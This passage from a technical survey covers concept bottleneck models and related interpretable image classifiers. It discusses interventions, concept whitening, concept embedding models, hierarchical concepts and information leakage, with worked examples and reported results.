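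Koh and colleagues argue that even an accurate probe isn't enough, because it doesn't show how to change the activations so that only one concept changes. Factorisation methods such as CRAFT partly solve this problem by changing the amount of one concept and rebuilding the activations. But they can only do this for the concepts they find, which may not include narrow joint space.

### Corrections from an oracle

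Koh and colleagues simulated interventions with an oracle, a program that replaces a predicted concept with its true label. On the x-rays, they corrected the concepts one at a time, starting with those that had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The independent model did slightly worse than the other two before any corrections but had the lowest error once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. This is expected, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values. A sequential label predictor is trained on the encoder's outputs instead. If the encoder never outputs more than 0.7 for "bone spur", even when the spur is obvious, the predictor learns to treat 0.7 as a definite yes, and a corrected value of 1 is outside the range it was trained on.

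Koh and colleagues trained one joint model on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts too little weight. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the label predictor had learned to use whatever values the encoder put in each concept's position, and those values no longer closely matched the concept's name. A doctor who corrected this model's reading of a bone spur could therefore get a less accurate grade.

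Koh and colleagues also replaced the three-layer label predictor for the x-rays with a linear one. Label and concept errors before intervention stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they say they don't know why. Perhaps the grade doesn't rise in proportion to the concepts. A linear predictor would then be inaccurate even with perfect concept values, and errors in the predicted concepts could hide this before intervention. Whatever the reason, two models with similar label and concept accuracy can differ considerably in how much they benefit from corrections.

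On CUB, the oracle corrected related attributes together in groups, since saying that a wing is black also implies that it isn't red. As before, corrections reduced the error substantially, and most of all for the independent model, but it took several groups to produce a large gain. The oracle chose the groups at random, so many corrections probably concerned attributes that didn't matter for identifying the bird.

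Correcting concepts is difficult in the sequential and joint models because they pass raw scores to the label predictor instead of probabilities, and a raw score has no natural value for "definitely present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they trained a joint model that passed on probabilities, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

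The CUB results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the oracle never makes a mistake and supplies the usual value for the species. To make the test more realistic, they avoided giving the model information about hidden parts of the bird. The main text describes correcting only visible attributes, but the appendix describes setting hidden ones to "absent". Setting them to "absent" could make the model less accurate, because a crow with hidden wings is still labeled "black wings" in training.

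The x-ray labels allow a more realistic test because most of the concept values came from a single radiologist, while at least two radiologists graded each knee. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They did not test this, since no radiologist used the model in the study.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A network that learns to recognise gulls by the sea behind them will fail when a gull stands in a car park. To test whether bottleneck models rely less on backgrounds, Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species, so the robins might instead be on grassy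 plains.

The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept. In the training photographs, each species has only one kind of background, but each concept belongs to at least ten species and so appears with at least ten kinds. The background is therefore a much better clue to the species than to any single concept.

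The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half of the birds. Their concept error was about 7%, roughly twice as high as on ordinary CUB, which suggests that the encoder also relied partly on the backgrounds. As with the crow behind the branch, an encoder could have identified the species from its surroundings and filled in its usual attributes. Pasted birds may also be harder to recognise.

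Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have the same effect. The design favours concepts because it ties each background to a species rather than to a concept. If every bird with black wings had appeared against the sky, the encoder could have learned to detect "black wings" from the sky, and the bottleneck would have protected much less against a change of background.

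### Why a bottleneck can need less data

Koh and colleagues also sketch a mathematical case where a bottleneck helps. The input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The standard model predicts the label directly from the inputs by linear regression. The independent bottleneck model uses one regression for the concepts and another for the label.

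A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the limit is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. The standard model has to estimate 1,000 weights from a noisy label, while the bottleneck model estimates most of its weights from the much less noisy concepts. Swapping the two variances raises the limit to 0.91, and the advantage nearly disappears.

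Cutting the excess error to a tenth can still reduce the total error only modestly. With 10,000 training examples and inputs of variance 1, the formulas in the proof give a total error of about 1.22 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck model, while the best possible predictor has an error of 1.10. The comparison somewhat favors the bottleneck model, because the proof assumes a separate set of 10,000 examples for each of its halves.

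The limit is always below 1 when there are fewer concepts than inputs. This result assumes that the inputs affect the label only through the concepts, which may not hold for a real list of concepts, so a bottleneck could still hurt.

The result may not explain the x-ray findings either. Ten concepts are few compared with the number of pixels, as the formula requires for a large benefit. But the concepts should also be less noisy than the label, and here they may well be noisier. A single radiologist recorded the bone spurs and bone hardening, while two radiologists graded each knee and a third settled some disagreements.

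### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, also train a network on named concepts but don't require it to predict labels only through them. They object that methods such as TCAV assume a trained network represents different concepts in different directions, although nothing in its training requires this. Concept whitening changes one layer so that selected concepts lie along separate axes.

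Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations are (10, 11) for a typical picture of a bed and (11, 10) for a typical picture of a person. Measured from zero, the two directions are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, because both points are far from zero and close together. Subtracting the average, (10.5, 10.5), changes the activations to (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in opposite directions. A similar problem arises when the activations form a long, thin cloud, but subtracting the average doesn't fix it.

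Concept whitening transforms each vector of activations z into

QᵀW(z − μ)

The vector μ is the average activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means it transforms them so that every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. Rotating the whitened activations preserves these properties, so Q can be any rotation. For each concept, the method averages the positions of the example pictures along that concept's axis, and it chooses the Q that makes the sum of these averages as large as possible.

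Ordinary batches of images train the network to predict labels while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, pictures of the concepts update Q while the rest of the network stays fixed. The concept pictures can come from a different dataset, so the main training images need no concept labels, and the method requires much less labeling than a bottleneck model.

Chen and colleagues tested the new layer on four networks that classify scenes from Places365. They took the concepts from MS COCO, a dataset in which people marked 80 kinds of object, such as "person" and "bed". The layer replaces batch normalisation, a standard component, so they could start from trained networks and train for only one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case. For a ResNet18 it fell from 54.5% to 53.9%, and for a ResNet50 it rose from 54.7% to 54.9%.

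This is weak evidence against a trade-off, because each run used only three concepts. The network can use the layer's other, unnamed axes for anything, so the method restricts the network far less than a bottleneck does.

The method separated the concepts. With seven concepts in a ResNet18, the average cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in an ordinary network. Training an ordinary network to classify the concepts in the same layer left the similarity at around 0.74, so recognising concepts accurately doesn't by itself put them in separate directions. Some of the improvement is expected, since whitening removes correlations between axes by design. In a more independent test, Chen and colleagues ranked new pictures by their position along a concept's axis. These rankings generally distinguished the concept from others better than TCAV's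 directions did.

They also tested whether the network uses an axis, by shuffling that axis's values among the test images and measuring how much the prediction error rose. Shuffling the "airplane" values made the network worse at recognising airfields but had almost no effect on how well it recognised bedrooms. This tests faithfulness directly, which the CoSy benchmark does not do.

A name can still be misleading. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer of the network, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis mostly showed something white or grey on a blue background. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". They treat this as a useful discovery about what early layers can represent, and it is useful to someone who looks at the images, but a person who read only the axis label would get the wrong idea.

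Chen and colleagues also recognise that requiring uncorrelated axes may be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" usually occur together. They suggest grouping related concepts and removing correlations only between groups. Even with uncorrelated axes, correcting one concept would be less reliable than in a bottleneck model. An axis uncorrelated with "airplane" can still carry nonlinear information about aeroplanes, and the rest of the network could keep using that information after the correction.

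## Concept embedding models: a vector for each concept

The 112 attributes of the CUB birds nearly determine the species, but many concept lists leave out something the label depends on. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built such a case from CelebA, a collection of face photographs with attribute labels. They took eight yes-or-no attributes, made each of the 256 possible combinations a class, and gave their models labels for only six of the attributes. Each set of six values then fits four classes. If those four classes were equally likely, a model that knew only the six correct values would pick the right class 25% of the time.

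An earlier remedy, the hybrid bottleneck, adds unlabelled units next to the concept units. These extra units can learn any information useful for the prediction, so accuracy recovers. But because that information bypasses the named concepts, correcting a concept may leave the prediction unchanged, as Koh and colleagues had warned.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept embedding model (CEM), which has no unlabelled units and represents each named concept by a vector instead of a single number. A vector can hold more information than whether the concept is present. They hoped that interventions would keep working because all of this information is attached to some named concept.

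### Two vectors and a probability

An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a list of numbers h. The CEM then takes the following steps for the concept "black wings".

1. Two small layers compute two vectors from h. The active vector c⁺ represents the concept being present, and the inactive vector c⁻ represents it being absent.
2. A scoring function computes the probability that the concept is present, p = σ(W[c⁺, c⁻] + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All concepts share the same W and b.
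3. The model mixes the two vectors: c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end, go to a linear label predictor.

Suppose c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1) for a photograph of a crow, and the model wrongly gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). A birdwatcher who sees the black wings sets this probability to 1, and the label predictor receives (2, 0) instead.

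Both vectors depend on the photograph, so another crow might have an active vector of (1.8, 0.3). If neither vector changed between photographs, the mixture would depend only on p, and the model would be equivalent to a bottleneck with one number per concept. Any extra accuracy must therefore come from differences between photographs that p doesn't capture.

The vectors also make the label predictor harder to interpret. On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers, so the predictor receives 1,792 numbers and has 358,400 weights, compared with 22,400 in Koh and colleagues' model. Users see the list of probabilities as the explanation, but the label predictor receives those probabilities only through the vectors.

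### Random corrections during training

The training loss is the label error plus α times the concept error, much like the loss for Koh and colleagues' joint model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set α to 5 on CUB and 1 on the other datasets.

"Concept Embedding Models" also introduced RandInt, which simulates interventions during training. For each concept independently, RandInt has a 25% chance of replacing the predicted probability p with the true value. On CUB, this replaces about 28 of the 112 concept predictions for each training photograph.

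In the crow example, the label error would normally adjust mainly the inactive vector, which has a weight of 0.9 in the mixture. When RandInt sets p to 1, the error adjusts only the active vector, so this vector learns to be useful after an intervention. Higher RandInt probabilities made interventions more effective but lowered accuracy slightly, and the benefit levelled off at a probability of around 0.25.

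RandInt helped the other models less. It slightly improved bottlenecks with one number per concept on CUB and seemed to hurt them on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected this because such a model has no spare capacity to adjust when a correct concept value isn't enough to determine the label, so it may learn to rely on the concept less.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Besides CUB and CelebA, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used three synthetic tasks, each with two or three yes-or-no concepts.

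- In XOR, the label is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true.
- In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden random numbers, and the label is whether the first two have a positive sum.
- In Dot, there are two random arrows in a plane. Each concept records which side of a fixed line one arrow points to, and the label is whether the arrows point in broadly the same direction.

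They compared the CEM with a network trained without concept labels, a hybrid bottleneck of the same size, and two scalar bottlenecks, which use one number per concept. The Boolean version rounds each concept's probability to 0 or 1, and the fuzzy version passes it on unrounded. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | No concept labels | Boolean | Fuzzy | Hybrid | CEM |
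|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' table, the CEM beat the scalar bottlenecks by 49 points on Dot and beat the network without concept labels by 3.8 points on CelebA. Their discussion instead gives these gaps as 45 and 5 points.

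The synthetic results are weaker evidence about incomplete concepts than they seem, because every model has a linear label predictor. In XOR, the two concepts determine the label completely, and the scalar bottlenecks fail because no weighted sum of two concepts can represent "exactly one of them". A small nonlinear predictor, like the one Koh and colleagues used for x-rays, would solve the task. In Dot, the concepts are incomplete, but a nonlinear predictor with correct concept values could still get 75% right. More than half of the 49-point gap is therefore due to the choice of label predictor.

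On XOR, a linear predictor would fail if each vector depended only on its own concept, because it would again be adding up two separate contributions. In a CEM that gets 99% right, at least one vector must therefore contain information about the other concept or about the label itself. This is a form of leakage, which can also happen without vectors. In Trigonometry, correct signs alone allow 75% accuracy, yet the fuzzy bottleneck reached 98.4%, presumably because its probabilities also indicated how far each hidden number was from zero.

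On CelebA, the CEM outperformed a network trained without concept labels, but its vectors may not be the reason. The hybrid model did about as well as the CEM, and both learned from six attribute labels that the ordinary network never received. As with Koh and colleagues' multitask model, the extra labels may have helped both models learn better features.

On CUB, the CEM was 3.7 points more accurate than the network without concept labels. All of these models used a ResNet-34 and scored below the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck reached with Inception-V3, so the table is more useful for comparing designs than for judging how accurate scalar bottlenecks can be.

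Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM on only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, and its accuracy stayed almost the same, at 76.8%. They see this as evidence that CEMs need fewer concept labels. The result also suggests that most of the accuracy doesn't depend on which concepts people have named.

### Correct and incorrect interventions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated interventions much as Koh and colleagues did, by correcting randomly chosen concepts or, on CUB, groups of related concepts. The CEM's accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts. The hybrid model's accuracy hardly changed, and after several corrections it was lower than even that of the scalar bottlenecks.

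Whether a CEM outperforms scalar bottlenecks depends on how complete the concept list is. On CelebA, where the list is incomplete, the CEM did much better than scalar models trained jointly, sequentially or independently. On CUB, the jointly and independently trained fuzzy models tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM. One number per concept may therefore work better when the concept list is complete and an expert is available to correct the predicted concepts.

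They also set concepts to the wrong value to simulate an expert who makes mistakes. The scalar bottlenecks lost accuracy quickly, the hybrid model's accuracy hardly changed, and the CEM's accuracy fell only after a few mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the CEM tolerates some mistakes because the "incorrect" embeddings still carry information about the task.

Suppose the inactive vector for "black wings" is (0, 1) in photographs of crows and (0, 3) in photographs of gulls. If a user wrongly marks a crow's wings as not black, the label predictor receives (0, 1) and can still recognise the crow. This protects users from their own mistakes. But it also means that when a user asks what the model would predict if the wings weren't black, the prediction still depends partly on the original crow, even though Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list such counterfactual questions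 as one use of interventions.

### The concept alignment score

Concept accuracy was similar for all the models with concept labels, and it depends only on p, so it can't measure whether the rest of a vector fits the concept's name. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score (CAS) for this purpose. For each concept, they cluster the test images by that concept's vector and check whether images in the same cluster have the same concept label. The homogeneity of a clustering is

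h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C)

Here H(C) is the entropy of the concept labels, which measures the uncertainty about an image's label, and H(C | Π) is the entropy that remains once one knows the image's cluster. For example, eight birds, four of which have black wings, might be split into two clusters of four. If one cluster contains all the black-winged birds, h is 1. If one cluster contains three of them and the other contains one, h is only 0.19. The CAS averages h over all concepts and over many cluster counts, from two up to the number of test images.

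That upper limit makes the scores look better than they are. When every image has its own cluster, no cluster can be mixed, so h is 1 whatever the vectors are. Even the network without concept labels scored between 57 and 82 out of 100 on the five datasets.

The CEM scored highest on CUB (86.1) and CelebA (79.5), and about as high as the best scalar bottleneck on the synthetic tasks. The hybrid model did badly on some synthetic tasks, scoring 72.7 on Dot compared with the CEM's 96.0. Its low score on Dot is not surprising, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues clustered the images by all the hybrid model's unlabelled units plus one concept unit, which on Dot meant 254 unlabelled numbers and one labelled number.

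A more serious problem is that on CUB, the network without concept labels scored 82.1, higher than the Boolean bottleneck (81.2) and the fuzzy one (80.8), which were both trained with them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this happened because some attributes occur mainly in particular species. With class-level concept labels, the problem extends to every concept, because a vector that encoded only the species could get a perfect score on all of them.

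The CAS therefore measures whether a vector separates images with a concept from images without it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a concept's representation should keep all the information about that concept and nothing else about the image. The CAS rewards the first property but doesn't penalize extra information.

There is direct evidence that a CEM's vectors contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. When photographs were compared by their vectors for "has white wings", a photograph's nearest neighbours tended to show the same kind of bird. In another experiment, simple linear classifiers used the vectors of the CEM trained on 28 concepts to predict the other 84. They were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid model, though always answering "absent" would already be right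 about 90% of the time, as with Koh and colleagues' probes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the CEM's vectors are more interpretable. They are certainly more informative, but a user who reads the label "white wings" has no way of knowing that the vector also describes the beak.

### Finding new concepts inside the vectors

The extra information in a concept's vector can mislead someone who assumes the vector encodes only the named concept, but it can also be a source of new concepts. *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it*, a 2024 workshop paper by Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, introduced Concept Excavation, which searches for concepts in the vectors of a trained CEM.

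For each concept, the method splits the images by whether the model predicts the concept is present or absent, then clusters the vectors in each set with k-means. Clustering both sets together would probably just rediscover the original concept. The method takes the set with the clearest clusters and labels the images in its largest cluster as having a new concept. It labels the images furthest from that cluster as lacking the new concept and those in between as "unsure". It then trains a new CEM from scratch with the added labels and repeats the process.

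In one test, each image showed a pair of handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the task was to predict their sum. The only concepts supplied were whether each digit was greater than three. Concept Excavation found a cluster for "the second digit is five" among the images where the second digit was greater than three.

It found ten concepts on each of four datasets, and nearly all of them matched a concept from a list that Hill and colleagues had withheld from training. Adding the concepts it found usually had little effect on task accuracy, but lowered it by 10% on photographs of animals. The ten rounds took about 14 hours on average.

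Correcting the new concepts improved predictions only slightly at best and sometimes made them worse. One concept suggests a possible reason. It matched "the second digit is one", but surprisingly few of its images had zero as the first digit. The cluster apparently reflected both digits, so setting the concept based on the second digit alone would give the label predictor slightly wrong information.

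### Hierarchies of concepts

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) replaced the clustering with sparse autoencoders. Their method, Concept Splitting, trains one autoencoder on the vectors where a concept is present and another on those where it is absent, and treats each learned direction as a possible sub-concept. This avoids retraining the model after every discovery.

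The sub-concepts then go into a hierarchical CEM, or HiCEM. For "contains fruit", the model computes a vector and a probability for each sub-concept, such as "contains apples" and "contains pears". The active vector for fruit is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its probability. The probability of fruit is

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that imply fruit, and p⁻ is the highest among those that imply its absence. If apples have a probability of 0.9, pears 0.2 and the likeliest sign of no fruit 0.3, the probability of fruit is 0.8.

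A user can correct either level. Confirming apples also confirms fruit, which saves a step, but it sets the probability of every other kind of fruit to zero. For a fruit salad with apples and pears, correctly confirming apples would therefore wrongly rule out pears.

These are the task accuracies on three datasets, in per cent. PseudoKitchens consists of computer-generated kitchen scenes, and the model has to name the recipe from the ingredients.

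| Model | Digit sums | CUB | PseudoKitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 94 | 80 | 67 |
| Scalar bottleneck | 23 | 65 | 66 |
| CEM | 92 | 76 | 66 |
| CEM with the new sub-concepts | 93 | 79 | 66 |
| HiCEM | 92 | 74 | 65 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that HiCEMs offer more detail without reducing accuracy, since they were never more than two points below the CEM. On CUB, however, an ordinary CEM given the same sub-concepts as a flat list was five points more accurate than the HiCEM. Correcting sub-concepts improved the HiCEM more than the flat model on CUB and PseudoKitchens, but the HiCEM started from lower accuracy on both, so it had more room to improve.

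Corrections worked better overall than with Concept Excavation. Most sub-concept interventions raised accuracy, and the rest had no effect or lowered it very slightly.

The names are less certain. On ImageNet, 20 people judged that automatically named sub-concepts belonged under their parent concept 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for random words. They said that images labelled with a sub-concept matched its name in 54.8% of cases and didn't in 38.7%. Random images matched 0.9% of the time, but that is a very easy baseline to beat.

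For the other datasets, Hill and colleagues kept only the sub-concepts that matched a withheld list of human labels. The HiCEM predicted these well, with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. The vectors therefore contain recognisable sub-concepts, but it is unclear from these results how many unrecognisable directions were found alongside them. Someone without such a list would have to sort through the directions by looking at example images.

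*Digging Deeper* (2026), by the same three researchers, added another level, so that a model given only the concept "contains fruit" can find apples and then red apples. A hierarchical sparse autoencoder first finds up to 4,096 directions, then searches for up to 512 finer ones within each. A finer direction can be active only when its parent is. On kitchen scenes with several varieties of apple, potato and pepper, the model predicted the matched sub-concepts with an average AUC of 0.80 and the finer ones with 0.79.

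The deeper model's task accuracy there was 58%, compared with 57% for a HiCEM and 60% for a scalar bottleneck that used only the broad concepts. Correcting some of the discovered concepts reduced accuracy, particularly on these kitchen scenes. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the automatically generated labels are the cause, but haven't tested this.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) arranges the concept vectors so that their geometry matches a given hierarchy. This avoids having to interpret discovered concepts, but people must write the hierarchy first.

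### Concepts with uncertain values

A CEM gives each photograph one active and one inactive vector per concept, even if a branch hides the bird's wings. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) instead represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. A wide distribution indicates high uncertainty about the concept, and the model uses the concept uncertainties to derive the uncertainty of the label. A user can then see whether an identification is uncertain because of the wings or the beak.

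According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), this model, ProbCBM, gave higher uncertainty for pictures of birds and other animals when the relevant part was obscured. Uncertainty was also higher where predictions were less accurate, and it helped users choose which concepts to correct.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a less favourable result. On randomly chosen test images, ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see, while the paper's own method gave higher values. The comparison covers only a few images, and it may be unfair to ProbCBM because the paper measures ProbCBM's uncertainty by multiplying the variances of all the numbers in a vector, then rescaling the product to lie between 0 and 1. With 16 numbers, reducing each variance by a fifth would shrink the product by 97%, so moderately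 uncertain concepts could look almost certain.

ProbCBM describes how uncertain each concept is, whereas *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz et al., 2024) models how concepts vary together. When a user confirms that a bird has black wings, the model also updates correlated concepts, such as a black tail. This can save several corrections on a typical crow, but it could introduce a new mistake on a bird with black wings and a white tail.

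## Information leakage: when a concept carries more than its name says

A concept embedding can carry a lot of extra information, but even a single number can carry some. Suppose a bottleneck model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.91 for every raven and 0.97 for every crow. Both species have black wings, so its concept accuracy is perfect. A linear label predictor can still tell them apart with the score 100(p − 0.94), which is −3 for ravens and 3 for crows. A user who reads the explanation correctly learns that the bird has black wings, but the model identified the species from the difference between 0.91 and 0.97.

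If a birdwatcher confirms that a raven's wings are black by setting p to 1, the score rises to 6 and the model's answer changes from the correct "raven" to "crow".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of that concept, and Y the class label.

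- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where j is another concept

If the data contain only ravens and crows, in equal numbers, the true label for "black wings" provides 0 bits about the species and the model's probability provides 1 bit. The task leakage is therefore 1 bit. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the distinction from earlier work on measuring leakage, including *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), by Makonnen and colleagues. Researchers can only estimate these quantities in real models, because the representations are continuous and often have many dimensions.

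Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the encoder for anything that helps predict the label. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 on CUB. At that weight, an output of 0.91 instead of 0.97 for a concept that is present adds about 0.0006 to the total loss, which is tiny compared with the reduction in label loss from telling two species apart.

Sequential training removes this incentive, but the probability still varies with the bird's appearance. If crows have glossier feathers, the encoder's predictions may be consistently more confident for them, and a label predictor trained on those outputs can use the difference. Embeddings can leak even more information, because the concept loss constrains only the probability and not the rest of the vector.

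### Predicting from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image, and an encoder that always output zero would have been perfect. Someone who knew only the true concept labels would have to guess and would be right 50% of the time, but the sequentially trained model reached 69% accuracy.

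The encoder's outputs depended on how much each image looked like a four or a five, which varied among the other digits. The output for "is a four" correlated at −0.72 with the images' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Even meaningless concepts can be useful for prediction. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and used the side an image fell on as a concept. They then predicted whether the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 were odd or even, using either yes-or-no concept values or the encoder's probabilities.

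| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The yes-or-no values also became informative, because the answers to 100 random questions describe an image fairly well. If these values are the true labels, this isn't leakage under the definitions above, but it means a model can predict well from yes-or-no concepts that have no meaning.

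A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues tested models on whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, but supplied only the signs of the first two as concepts. Those signs match half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third sign, which a model using only the two signs has to guess, so its accuracy should be at most 75% (the paper puts the maximum at about 83%). A jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

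They then added an unlabelled unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept and leave the other two free of leaked information. The AUCs fell only to 0.68 and 0.69, and the new unit didn't reliably learn the missing sign. Concept whitening didn't prevent leakage either. On a digit task, the axes were uncorrelated, yet Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any single axis.

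Leakage makes it risky to draw conclusions about the world from a bottleneck model. Even if a model's value for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, the tremors themselves may have little to do with it. As a diagnostic, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy when it uses concept probabilities with its accuracy when it uses yes-or-no values. A large gap suggests that the concept list is irrelevant to the task or needs refining.

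### One concept in place of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in the knee x-ray task. They trained bottleneck models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with an oracle, a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the bottleneck passed on only that concept, no model should do much better than the oracle.

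The oracle's error in the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. The best of these joint models was almost as accurate as one with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. A single number labelled as one feature of the knee therefore contained most of the model's information about the grade.

The sequential models' errors were lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other. The gaps were mostly between 0.02 and 0.09, while results varied by less than 0.01 between training runs. This looks like a small amount of leakage, which fits the experiments with digits. Margeloiu and colleagues, however, say that the sequential models performed about as well as the oracle, since nothing in their training rewards leakage.

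### What rounding removes

Rounding every probability to 0 or 1 would make the raven and the crow in the opening example identical. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed hard bottlenecks, whose label predictor receives only these rounded values.

Rounding doesn't remove all leakage when concepts are correlated. Most birds with black wings also have black tails, so an encoder might learn to predict both concepts from the tail. It would then mark a bird with white wings and a black tail as having black wings. The rounded value for "black wings" would carry information about the tail, and if only one species has this coloring, the mistake may help identify it.

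Rounding also discards useful uncertainty. Suppose a photograph is so dark that a bird is equally likely to be all black or all white. An encoder that treats the concepts separately gives black wings with a white tail a 25% chance, when it should rule that combination out. Havasi and colleagues use an autoregressive model that predicts the concepts one after another, so its prediction for the tail can depend on the value already chosen for the wings. They also considered adding a side channel, and according to Espinosa Zarlenga, the version with one still responds well to corrections.

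In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega tested the autoregressive model without a side channel. On MPI3D, an image dataset, the models had to predict an object's shape from concepts describing other properties of the scene. The autoregressive model was right 24.2% of the time, while an ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time. Almost all of the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from leakage. On CUB, where the concepts are informative, the autoregressive model was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 75.5% compared with 77.6%.

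### Where the encoder looks

A concept value can also carry extra information because the encoder predicted it from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent models had this problem as well as joint ones, so joint training can't be the only cause. CUB's class-level labels are a likely cause, as in the example of the crow behind the branch.

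The paper shows only a few maps, and Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), by Raman and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments and theory. A model respects locality if its value for a concept depends only on the relevant part of the input, so that changing a bird's feet doesn't affect "black wings". Ordinary bottleneck models generally did not respect locality. Larger datasets with more varied combinations of concepts helped, because the encoder then had to distinguish the concepts.

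In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether better labels would solve the problem. They generated 10,000 images of three playing cards, each with its own concept labels. The concepts were the 52 possible cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. For each concept, they traced the encoder's output back to the pixels and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the right card.

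For most concepts, the share was between 70% and 80%. For a network trained without concept labels, it was between 30% and 40%, about what equal attention to all three cards would give.

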